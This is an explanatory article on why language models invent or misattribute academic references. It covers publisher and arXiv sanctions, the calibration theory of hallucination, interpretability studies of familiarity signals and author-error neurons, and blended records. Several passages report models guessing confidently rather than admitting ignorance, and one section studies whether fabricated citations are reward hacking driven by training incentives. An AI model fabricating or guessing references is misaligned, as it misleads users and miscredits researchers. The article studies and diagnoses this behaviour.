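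### Carelessness and deliberate fabrication

Whoever uploaded those records deliberately gave them false journals and dates. Brett Duane, a co-author of the dental paper that cited Cabanac, however, told Naddaf and Quill that his team had used ChatGPT to find possible references and accidentally included a corrupted one during drafting. The journal corrected the paper in March 2026.

An author can cite an invented work without using a model. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly an ACL paper from 2024. The paper does not exist, but more than one published paper cites it. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar also listed a real report on safe exploration in reinforcement learning without its first author, Alex Ray. Anyone who copies that entry denies Ray credit. Tay reports that in the survey accompanying *GhostCite*, 41.5% of 97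 researchers said they pasted BibTeX entries without checking them.

Errors may also pass from papers into models. Ansari traced one invented citation in a NeurIPS paper, for a depth-estimation method called "Neuralrgb-d", to an early version of another preprint, whose authors later removed the citation. He suspects a model learned the false reference from that version. The NeurIPS authors may instead have copied it, or both papers may have got it from similar models.

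Bienz and colleagues describe a case that looks much less innocent. One conference paper cited an article that did not exist in the place given. An unfinished text with the same title and empty figures did appear on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline, and the same profile has since added 40 similar papers. The timing is hard to explain as carelessness, though it does not prove that the citing authors planted the text.

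Sakai and colleagues argue against automatic penalties because a false reference looks the same however it came about. They recommend software that warns authors before they submit. Naddaf and Quill report that David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini would treat false references as research misconduct in reviews and bibliometric studies that base their conclusions on non-existent works as data, because inventing a source there amounts to inventing data.

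### Rules and sanctions

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked model output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote on X that the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence", and gave hallucinated references as one example. 404 Media quotes him as saying that with such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper". According to Tay, after the ban a peer-reviewed venue must accept any further paper before the author can post it on arXiv.

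arXiv uses a detection algorithm and reader complaints to find offenders, according to CERN Courier (2026). Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The standard of proof also limits the ban's reach. A citation to a non-existent paper may meet it, but a citation to a real paper with two wrong co-authors probably will not, because people also make that mistake without AI.

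Since October 2026, arXiv has also limited each author to two submissions a month, the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports. Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap while the site improves its moderation, in arXiv's notice of the change, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had almost doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The limit doesn't address references directly, but it may give moderators more time for each paper.

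The machine-learning conference ICLR screens manuscripts' references. For its 2026 meeting, GPTZero used its software to check more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for checking by hand. The flagged errors included citations that credited people who had no connection with the cited work. The programme chairs told Naddaf and Quill that they had rejected every paper in which they found hallucinated references, but would not say how many.

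Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references and does not let authors resubmit them.

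Publishers act much less often once a paper is in print. Tay recounts that Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. But Maxim Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected, which means only about 45 of the 2,810 had drawn any action.

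## Why does a model remember some references and guess at others?

A language model learns a reference through repeated exposure during training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and papers. A famous paper appears there thousands of times, in reference lists, lecture notes and blog posts, while an obscure one may appear only in an index, on its authors' CVs and in a few later papers. Carlini and colleagues, whose work Niimi builds on, found that the chance of a model reproducing a text exactly rises with the logarithm of the number of copies. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore raises that chance about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

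Niimi tested whether references follow the same rule, using citation counts as a stand-in for the number of copies. He had GPT-4.1 list five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics without search, then checked all 100 references by hand on Google Scholar. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing.

For 81 of the 83 real papers, Niimi then compared the model's reference with the true record, using a similarity score that approaches 1 as two texts become identical. The score rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75), along the line

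$$\text{similarity} \approx 0.129 + 0.088\,\ln(\text{citations}).$$

On this line, a paper with 10 citations scores 0.33, one with 1,000 scores 0.74, and one with 10,000 scores 0.94. Each doubling of the citation count adds about 0.06.

Niimi also reports two citation thresholds. The lower, about 90 citations, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the same scores. Niimi interprets it as the point where the model begins to recall records instead of assembling them. The upper, about 1,200, comes from the least-cited paper (1,248 citations) in a cluster of near-perfect copies. Niimi concludes that the model reproduces records almost word for word above this threshold.

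That claim is too strong, because some of Niimi's own examples contradict it. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer's paper on Switch Transformers, a model design, has 3,143 citations. GPT-4.1 gave the right title but credited the paper to Shazeer, He, Strope, Roy and Wu. It also gave the right title for a self-supervised learning survey that has 2,613 citations, but got every author wrong. Near-perfect recall therefore becomes possible at around 1,200 citations, but the model still names the wrong authors for many papers above that level.

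### Which parts of a reference come first

Niimi looked at seven fields in the 68 partly correct references to see how each one improved with citations.

| Field | Correlation with log citations | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 | Improves from fairly low citation counts |
| First author | 0.50 | Improves from fairly low citation counts |
| Co-authors | 0.57 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
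| Journal or conference | 0.37 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
| Pages | 0.31 | Unreliable even for famous papers |
| Volume | 0.25 | Unreliable even for famous papers |
| Year | 0.04 | No trend |

The likely reason is that people mention titles and first authors in many kinds of text, while venues and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. Co-authors' names are often replaced by "et al.", so a model can train on a hundred discussions of a paper by "Fedus et al." that never name Zoph. This fits the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, in which models often got the first author right and invented the rest.

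The result for years is less convincing. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a plausible date from the topic, but the prompt asked for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. All four faulty references that Niimi sets beside the true records are dated 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022. The model may have copied the year from the template. The analysis also leaves out the 15 perfect references, in which the model got the year right. Topaz and colleagues, by contrast, found few wrong years in verifiable references.

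The thresholds are also rough because they come from one model, one discipline and 100 references. Niimi could not count how often each paper appeared in the training data and used citation counts instead, which are an imperfect substitute, partly because developers remove duplicate text before training. The counts date from October 2025, 16 months after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, so they include citations the model cannot have seen. The general pattern is more trustworthy than the numbers 90 and 1,200, since Rao and Callison-Burch also found far fewer errors in references to popular papers.

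### A minimum error rate for facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some errors would remain even if the training data were perfect. Their proof starts from an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample appear exactly once, about a fifth of the facts in the next batch will be new.

The proof also relies on calibration. A model is calibrated if statements it produces with a given probability are, on average, equally common in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it rewards good prediction. A calibrated model must produce new statements about as often as real text does, but it cannot distinguish true ones from false ones. Since far more of the possible new statements are false, nearly all of those it produces will be false.

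In its simplest form, the theorem gives a lower limit on *h*, the share of the model's statements that are false. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$h \;\ge\; m - c - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and *m* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. The term *c* measures miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1. False statements outnumber true ones by at least $e^{s}$ to one, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the inequality fails.

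Kalai and Vempala assume that the documents are independent, that each contains at most one fact of the relevant kind, and that all of these facts are true. They also assume that the model writes without a prompt. Their most important assumption, which they call regularity, is that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement more likely than another.

To see the size of the terms, take a million documents, each pairing one paper with one of its authors. Suppose that 200,000 of the pairs appear only once, so *m* is 0.2. If each paper has three authors and a million researchers might have written it, false pairs outnumber true ones by about 333,000 to one. With $\delta$ at 0.05, the last two terms are about 0.0002 and 0.0054:

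$$h \ge 0.2 - c - 0.0002 - 0.0054 \approx 0.194 - c.$$

A perfectly calibrated model would thus name the wrong person in at least 19.4% of the pairs it produced. A model that repeated only pairs it had seen would avoid all of these errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because about a fifth of the pairs in real text would be new. Its *c* would be at least 0.194, so the lower limit on its error rate would fall to zero.

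### How far the theorem applies to references

Regularity, the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, fits authorship poorly. A paper on forest soils is much more likely to be by a soil scientist than by a randomly chosen researcher, and people tend to publish with the same colleagues. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that this assumption leaves no room for a model to guess correctly. They add a group of plausible statements, each with a fair chance of being true. If every plausible co-author has a one-in-ten chance of being right, the model can expect one correct guess in ten.

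Kalai and Vempala partly anticipate this objection by proving a version in which the most likely unseen statement can be up to *r* times as likely as the average one. This version multiplies the third term by *r*. In the example, an *r* of 100 reduces the minimum error rate only from 19.4% to about 17.7%, but an *r* of 1,000 reduces it to 1.5%. With a million researchers to choose from, a close colleague of the first author could easily be more than 1,000 times as likely as the average candidate. The guaranteed minimum would then be close to zero, although the model might still make many errors.

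*Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the theory, shows that the limit depends heavily on the other part of regularity, the requirement that unseen facts also be equally common in future text. Without it, the correction grows with the number of documents and eventually cancels the limit. In the example, the correction would be about 180, which makes the inequality meaningless.

Kalai and Vempala doubt that their theorem explains invented references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes, so few references occur only once in the training data. They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, because a model has to fit a vast number of other facts into the same weights. Niimi's examples support their view. GPT-4.1 named the wrong authors for Switch Transformers, although the correct names must have appeared many times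 in its training data.

The theorem applies separately to each type of fact, and it may matter more for co-authors because "et al." keeps many of their names out of print. Kalai and Vempala do not estimate how many co-author names appear only once, and even with that number, the formula would give only a minimum hallucination rate. When Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to treat this lower limit as an equation, the weights on *m* and *c* varied greatly with the model and data.

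### Why models guess instead of leaving a gap

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to facts that a model has seen but not retained. They consider a test in which a model judges statements, half of them true and half plausible errors. The model accepts every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They prove that its error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate on this test, apart from small corrections. A model that cannot distinguish the names of a paper's real co-authors from plausible wrong names will therefore sometimes write the wrong ones, whether it never saw the real names or saw them but retained too little.

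"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking three chatbots without web search for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai wrote *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. ChatGPT got the university right but the title and year wrong. DeepSeek credited Kalai with a different dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Llama with another at MIT in 2007.

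All three could have said they didn't know. After pretraining, developers train models to answer questions helpfully, and this stage could teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an author's name, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 points, while admitting doubt scores zero. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

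Their remedy is to state a confidence level *t* in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if the model's chance *p* of being right is greater than *t*:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t.$$

When *t* is 0.5, the scoring deducts one point for a wrong answer, and the model with 30% confidence loses an average of 0.4 points by guessing.

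Tests of references can reward guessing in the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch's accuracy figures give no credit for a missing DOI, so omitting a DOI scores the same as inventing one. In Topaz and colleagues' test, ranking models by correct answers would put the cautious Claude Opus 4.8 below Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.8 fabricated fewer references. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive, because such scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

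### Objections to the guessing argument

Some researchers think better scoring cannot solve the problem. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) presents hallucination as an unavoidable result of the transformer architecture, the standard design for language models. It relies on a 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli that no computable model can learn every computable function, so every model must be wrong about something. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be little use for finding literature, but it shows that a model can be ignorant without making things up. The 2024 proof also gives no reason to expect errors on any particular kind of question, such as who wrote a paper.

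Kalai and colleagues show that common tests reward guessing, but they don't run an experiment to find out whether this is why models guess. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for evidence in 12 open models (three model families, each at four stages of training). The models answered 900 questions about American case law, academic research and medicine. Naboulsi measured the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation, counting real titles credited to another work's authors as fabricated.

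When the prompt asked for at least two citations, that share rose from 34% to 74% in models that had been through further training. Asking for a longer answer raised it only to about 45%, so length alone doesn't explain the jump. In the three models that had only been pretrained, the share fell from 9% to under 1%, mainly because they seldom cited anything. In a fourth, added later, it rose from 48% to 72%.

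These results fit the guessing argument, but Naboulsi's main prediction failed. If training rewards models for bluffing, fabrication should increase most on questions about obscure but real works, where the incentive to bluff is strongest, but it increased about as much on questions about well-known works. Most of the increase also came in the first stage of further training, when a model imitates sample answers, before the stages that reward it for good answers. The models may have learned that a good answer includes references without learning to check that they exist. On whether reward is the cause, Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven".

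### How much current models guess

Models now vary widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. According to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test in November, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but at maximum effort it guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In late October, the firm's article on Gemini 4 Carbon put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

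This difference is easy to miss in an accuracy score. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one that guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 24 wrong answers, and one that guesses on 4% gives about two. These rates show that a leading model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, but they don't show which model is best at citing, because AA-Omniscience does not test references.

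### Why well-known authors benefit

Repetition favours famous work even when a model makes no mistakes, because the model is most likely to suggest the papers it remembers best. Niimi reports that Algaba and colleagues (2025) found that models choose references much as human authors do, but favour highly cited papers more strongly. A model may therefore leave out a little-known paper, and if it does cite one, it is more likely to name the wrong authors.

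Guessing can add to the advantage prolific researchers already have. Suppose a model has to name a co-author in a small field where one researcher appears on 30% of the papers and everyone else on far fewer. If the model picked names in proportion to how often it had seen them, it would choose that researcher 30% of the time. To get the most answers right, it should choose that researcher every time, even though this would falsely credit them with the other 70% of papers. This example only illustrates the incentive, but such an incentive would help explain why real people named in invented references tend to have long publication lists.

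If authors publish the references that models suggest, later models will train on more citations of the same famous papers. On Niimi's line, ten extra citations raise the similarity score by 0.06 for a paper that already has ten, but by only about 0.0001 for a paper with 10,000. The extra citations would thus go to papers whose records models already recall well, rather than to those where they would prevent the most errors.

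## What happens inside a model when it names an author?

When a model doesn't know the answer to a question about a scholar, it sometimes declines and sometimes guesses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied why this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to accompany one recognisable idea, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. To find these features, they built a second network that imitates parts of Claude but is easier to interpret, and traced how its features strengthened or weakened one another as it produced an answer. They then altered the same features in Claude itself to see whether its answers changed as the trace predicted.

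The researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised because it had no information about anyone of that name. The trace suggests that Claude declines by default. Any question to the assistant seems to activate a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer", which push Claude towards an apology. An unfamiliar name activates other features with the same effect. The name Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers instead. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude replies "Basketball".

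Lindsey and colleagues checked this by turning the known-answer features up or down. When they turned the features up in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they turned them down in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical".

### The paper Karpathy did not write

The same circuit can produce a misattribution. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, Claude wrongly named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the Anthropic study.

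Karpathy's name activated several of the known-person and known-answer features from the Jordan question, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually declined to answer. Activating them in the Batson question made the "can't answer" features less active, and Claude made up an answer.

The features that stop a refusal respond to how familiar the person is, even when the question is about the person's papers. Karpathy is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but that doesn't supply the title of a paper he wrote. Once the model begins to answer, a famous paper from his field is a plausible continuation, even if he didn't write it.

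Anthropic's plain-language account, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), attributes such errors to Claude recognising a name but knowing nothing else about the person. "Nothing else" is too strong for Karpathy, since Lindsey and colleagues think the guess drew on the model's knowledge that he works on deep learning. A single wrong answer also can't show that the model has not learned the title of any paper he wrote, because it might have named one if the question had been worded differently.

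The intervention is good evidence that these features helped cause this particular answer, but weaker evidence about citations in general. The researchers got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They often had to change features far beyond their normal strength, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the Jordan question. They also traced only why Claude answered at all, so their explanation of why it chose the ImageNet paper is an informed guess.

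### Familiar names and missing facts

Four months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found a similar signal in Google's open Gemma 2 models and replicated the result in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

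The researchers found one direction that was active almost only for known entities and another that was active almost only for unknown ones. A direction is a fixed pattern across the thousands of numbers that make up a model's internal state. Researchers can measure or strengthen this pattern. "Michael Jordan" activated the direction for known entities, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the one for unknown entities.

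Adding the unknown direction made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could even make it refuse a question about a famous player. Later parts of the model normally retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and adding the direction reduced that attention. Ferrando and colleagues had found the directions in the version without chat training, yet they also affected refusals in the chat version. Training a model to decline therefore probably reuses a familiarity signal that pretraining already created.

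A model can get two facts right about someone and still not know much about them. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) judged each fact separately and found that for 1,865 of 3,669 entities, about half, Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one fact but failed on at least one other. Their test of recall was lenient, since it accepted any correct word among the model's 500 likeliest. Even so, a model's familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether it has the particular fact a user wants.

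In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured this gap in four Polish models. Each answered questions about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 with invented names. Even in the smallest model, internal activity before the first word of the answer separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly. But under strict marking, which required a correct description in all five attempts, the smallest model succeeded for none of the famous athletes and the largest for only 19. More lenient marking raised these figures to 6 and 33. The models declined only twice in 2,520 answers, so their clear familiarity signal almost never led them to decline.

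In scholarship, a model can also recognise a work without recognising the people behind it. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people and named things. A model passed if it stated a specific, true fact that the question had not given away. On average, 92% of the models passed for named machine-learning methods and 40% for working researchers. The figure was 9% for people on the long author list of GPT-5's system card, which describes the model's safety tests.

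This may help explain why GPT-4.1 gave the right title for the Switch Transformers paper but mostly the wrong authors. The three models in *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) made fewer author errors on highly cited papers, as in Niimi's test.

### How far familiarity controls the answer

Later studies agree that models carry a familiarity signal but disagree about its effects. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) also used Gemma 2 2B and could perfectly separate real from made-up entities using the model's internal state. Yet when they added a direction that made this distinction, the model refused less often. Amplifying a single feature for unrecognised names up to 50-fold did not change refusals. A direction built from the opening words of cautious replies worked better, cutting invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

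The conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' findings may partly come from the teams intervening at different layers, or processing stages. The single feature is in layer 22 of the model's 26. Ferrando and colleagues found the clearest familiarity signals in the middle layers and traced some fact retrieval to layers 18 and 20. A change at layer 22 comes too late to affect that retrieval.

Even a successful intervention may change only the start of a reply. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) made Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, begin its replies like refusals on questions it had got wrong. Only about a third of those replies became refusals, and the rest ended up giving an answer. The opposite change turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. These interventions therefore seem to control how a reply opens but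 have little effect on the knowledge behind it. The Karpathy experiment is consistent with this, because suppressing the known-person features made the model refuse rather than name a paper Karpathy had written.

False familiarity persists in newer models. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two of the three models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, identified 14% to 20% of invented names as specific people. The kind of fact requested also matters. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), four models made up answers about invented subjects more often when the question asked for a kind of fact that a simple linear formula can predict from the model's representation of the subject.

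### Detecting a wrong author list

These experiments are about whether a model answers or declines. Chen and colleagues studied the contents of the answer, using a format that called for authors in every reference. Their main tool was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal state, in this case whether a field in a reference is wrong.

They fed generated references back into Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with tags around each field. They recorded the model's state at each word or word fragment of the author list, trained a probe on those states, and did the same for the other fields. They tested the probes on references about topics left out of the training set.

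Chen and colleagues scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen wrong example above a randomly chosen correct one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in different fields separately. If so, a signal that the title is right would be weak evidence that the author names are right.

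However, a probe can also fail on another field because the text looks different, as with a list of surnames and a year. Brzezinka ran into a similar problem when familiarity probes trained on people did much worse on cities. The questions about cities were worded differently, and once the wording matched, the probes scored at least 0.999. In a second model, Mistral-Small-24B, Chen and colleagues' probes transferred noticeably better between fields, so the separation is at least partly specific to Qwen.

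The probes also read the model's state at the names themselves, so they don't show that Qwen could have caught a wrong name before writing it. They might be detecting clues in the text, for example if made-up author lists contain more common surnames. Kazei checked for this by comparing each probe with classifiers that used only features of the question. On his questions, Qwen3-1.7B's internal state improved the prediction of correct answers by about three percentage points at most, which was within the noise. Chen and colleagues report no comparable check for author lists.

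### The 78 author neurons

To test for causes, Chen and colleagues adapted a method from *H-Neurons* (2025), which looks for individual neurons that signal false answers. Neurons are the small computing units within each layer, and the method covered 1,769,472 of them in Qwen. For each neuron, the researchers measured the relative size of its contribution to its layer's output,

$$c = \frac{|a|\,\lVert w\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert},$$

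where *a* is the neuron's activity, *w* the set of weights that carries this activity into the output, and *y* the output of the whole layer. They averaged *c* over the author list.

Next, they trained a regression to predict from these values whether the author list was wrong, with a penalty that reduced most neurons' weights to zero. They repeated this on 20 random half-samples and kept the neurons it selected in more than 60% of the runs. Of these, 78 were more active when the author list was wrong. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a check, no neuron reached the 60% threshold.

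They then had the model write new references while they multiplied the activity of the chosen neurons by a fixed factor. The table gives the results for authors and titles, including two experiments on neurons chosen for other fields.

| Change to the model | Authors correct | Title correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 76.3% |
| Author neurons × 4 | 8.5% | 70.2% |
| Author neurons × 2 | 13.3% | 77.6% |
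| Author neurons × 0.5 | 24.2% | 68.4% |
| Author neurons off | 23.7% | 69.1% |
| Random neurons off | 15.3% | 59.9% |
| Year neurons off | 23.2% | 77.8% |
| DOI neurons × 4 | 23.7% | 80.4% |

Amplifying the author neurons halved author accuracy, a fall of nine percentage points, and switching them off raised it by 6.2 points. But each test of chosen neurons used only about 100 references (ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt), so the gain amounts to about six more correct author lists. If the references were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way for the gain and about nine for the fall.

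The last two rows are a bigger problem for the claim that these neurons have a special role in author errors. Switching off the neurons chosen for wrong years improved author accuracy almost as much as switching off the author neurons did, and amplifying the DOI neurons, which should cause errors if it does anything, improved it exactly as much. Switching off the author neurons also lowered title accuracy by seven points, while the other two changes didn't lower it at all.

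The significance tests can't settle the matter, because they have at most five observations, one for each field. Amplification lowered accuracy in all five, which gives *p* = 0.031, or $1/2^5$. Chen and colleagues also compared switching off the chosen neurons with switching off random ones. The results favoured the chosen neurons in four fields, and they treated the fifth as a tie. That gives *p* = 0.062, or $1/2^4$, the lowest value the test can produce with four observations. Missing the usual 0.05 threshold is therefore no evidence against an effect, but four observations are too few to provide strong evidence for one. Compared with the unaltered model, switching off each field's own neurons helped titles and authors, barely changed DOIs, and made years and venues worse.

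Other researchers have found similar limits in the original method. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons predict errors and that suppressing them as a group affects accuracy, but found that the method picks a few representatives from larger clusters of neurons that behave alike. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, report that the neurons' AUC fell from 0.783 within a subject area to 0.563 in a different one. The 78 neurons are therefore probably a sample from a larger group, and may be of little use outside computer science.

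Most of the errors in this experiment seem to be misattributions of real works. The unaltered model got 76.3% of titles right but only 17.5% of author lists, so at least 58.8% of the references gave a correct title with wrong authors. With the author neurons turned off, about 76% of the author lists were still wrong. Suppressing neurons may help a model use names it has retained, but it cannot supply names missing from the weights.

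### What this means for namesakes

None of these experiments tests whether a model confuses two scholars who share a name, and some were designed to prevent that confusion. Li and Shi's questions stated each person's role and field. Tamoyan and colleagues specified the type of entity to distinguish Michael Jordan the computer scientist from the basketball player.

The Anthropic findings do suggest one way the confusion could start. If a familiar name can suppress a refusal, a model may be more likely to answer questions about an obscure scholar who shares a name with someone famous, and the answer might describe the famous person. A similar name might have the same effect, since the models in *When the Text Is Silent* reliably matched slightly altered spellings of public figures' names to those figures. That would help when a user mistyped a name, but would cause a false merge if the other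 spelling belonged to a different real person.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*. They gave five models sentences containing ambiguous names and measured how well the models' internal states separated into groups by entity. The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1, and somewhat lower, 0.66 to 0.8, when one entity had several names. In Llama-2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state started out mixed together but were clearly separate by layer 8, after the model had combined the name with the surrounding words.

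Models can therefore distinguish between namesakes when the context makes clear who or what the name refers to. A reference to a paper by "W. Wang" gives only a title, a venue and perhaps some co-authors as context, and Sakata and colleagues did not test whether that is enough to identify the right Wang.

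## How do separate papers and people with the same name get blended?

Niimi's best example of blended papers involves generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network learns to make realistic images by trying to fool another. Ian Goodfellow and seven colleagues introduced GANs in a 2014 conference paper, and a second version of the paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. GPT-4.1 credited them with a third work that does not exist.

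| Field | GPT-4.1's reference | The 2014 paper | The 2020 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives | Generative adversarial nets | Generative adversarial networks |
| Venue | Communications of the ACM | Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems | Communications of the ACM |
| Year | 2023 | 2014 | 2020 |
| Volume, issue, pages | 66(2), 84–96 | 27, 2672–2680 | 63(11), 139–144 |

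The false title starts with the 2014 paper's title, and the venue comes from the 2020 article. Niimi points out that surveys of GANs use wording similar to the rest of the title. "A Review and New Perspectives" is the exact subtitle of *Representation Learning*, a famous 2013 survey by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent. Bengio and Courville co-wrote both GAN papers, so the model may have mixed in another of their works.

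This is a composite reference, like the one on RFM analysis, but most of its parts come from the same group, so the harm is milder. Goodfellow and colleagues get credit for a review they never wrote, and the people who did review GANs may lose a citation. Courville loses credit too, because the reference omits him, as does the record Niimi compared it with. An older version of APA style, the format requested in the prompt, replaced the seventh name in a list of eight with dots. Courville is seventh, so the model may have learned the shortened list.

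Niimi counted the reference as a faulty version of the 2020 article and gave it a similarity score of 0.914. The Switch Transformers reference, which had the right title but mostly the wrong authors, scored 0.864. A mixture of near-identical records resembles each of them, so a high similarity score is weak evidence that a reference is accurate.

### Interference between similar papers

The 2020 article has 19,612 citations, so the error is unlikely to have occurred because the article appeared too rarely in the training data. Niimi instead suggests interference, where the model may combine details from more than one well-known paper when their titles and authors are similar.

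He compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that stores each pattern as a low point in a landscape. Given part of a pattern, the network moves downhill to the nearest low point and recovers the whole pattern. If two patterns are very similar, their low points can merge into one between them, called a spurious attractor, and the network then recalls a blend it never stored.

The comparison has some mathematical basis. Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different words, works like one step of a modern Hopfield network. The output is a weighted average of the stored patterns $x_i$:

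$$\text{output} = \sum_i p_i x_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_i$ measures how well the cue matches pattern *i*. If two patterns match with scores of 5 and 1, their weights are 98% and 2%, and the output is nearly a copy of the first. With scores of 5 and 4.9, the weights are 52% and 48%, and the output is a blend.

Niimi calls this an analogy, and it has not been demonstrated as a mechanism. In attention, the stored patterns represent the words of the current text. The prompt contained no GAN papers, so GPT-4.1 had to draw on its weights. The result about attention does not show that the weights store each paper as a low point in a landscape. Niimi did not examine GPT-4.1's internal activity, and he describes only one clear case of interference.

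A simpler explanation, that the model copied the sample year from the prompt, fits this case about as well. The prompt's template put the year before the title, so if the model wrote Goodfellow's name and then copied 2023, neither real paper matched the date and a new title became more likely. The volume number also fits the false year, since *Communications of the ACM* publishes one volume a year and volume 63 belongs to 2020. Niimi could test the two explanations by removing the date from the prompt and comparing papers that have close doubles with equally cited papers that don't.

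### Why a name is a poor key

In a database, a key is a value that identifies exactly one record. A paper's title usually comes close to being a key, though the GAN papers are an exception, but a personal name often doesn't. In both training data and search results, text about different people named W. Wang uses the same name, usually without an ID showing which one it means. The model has to work this out from the surrounding words.

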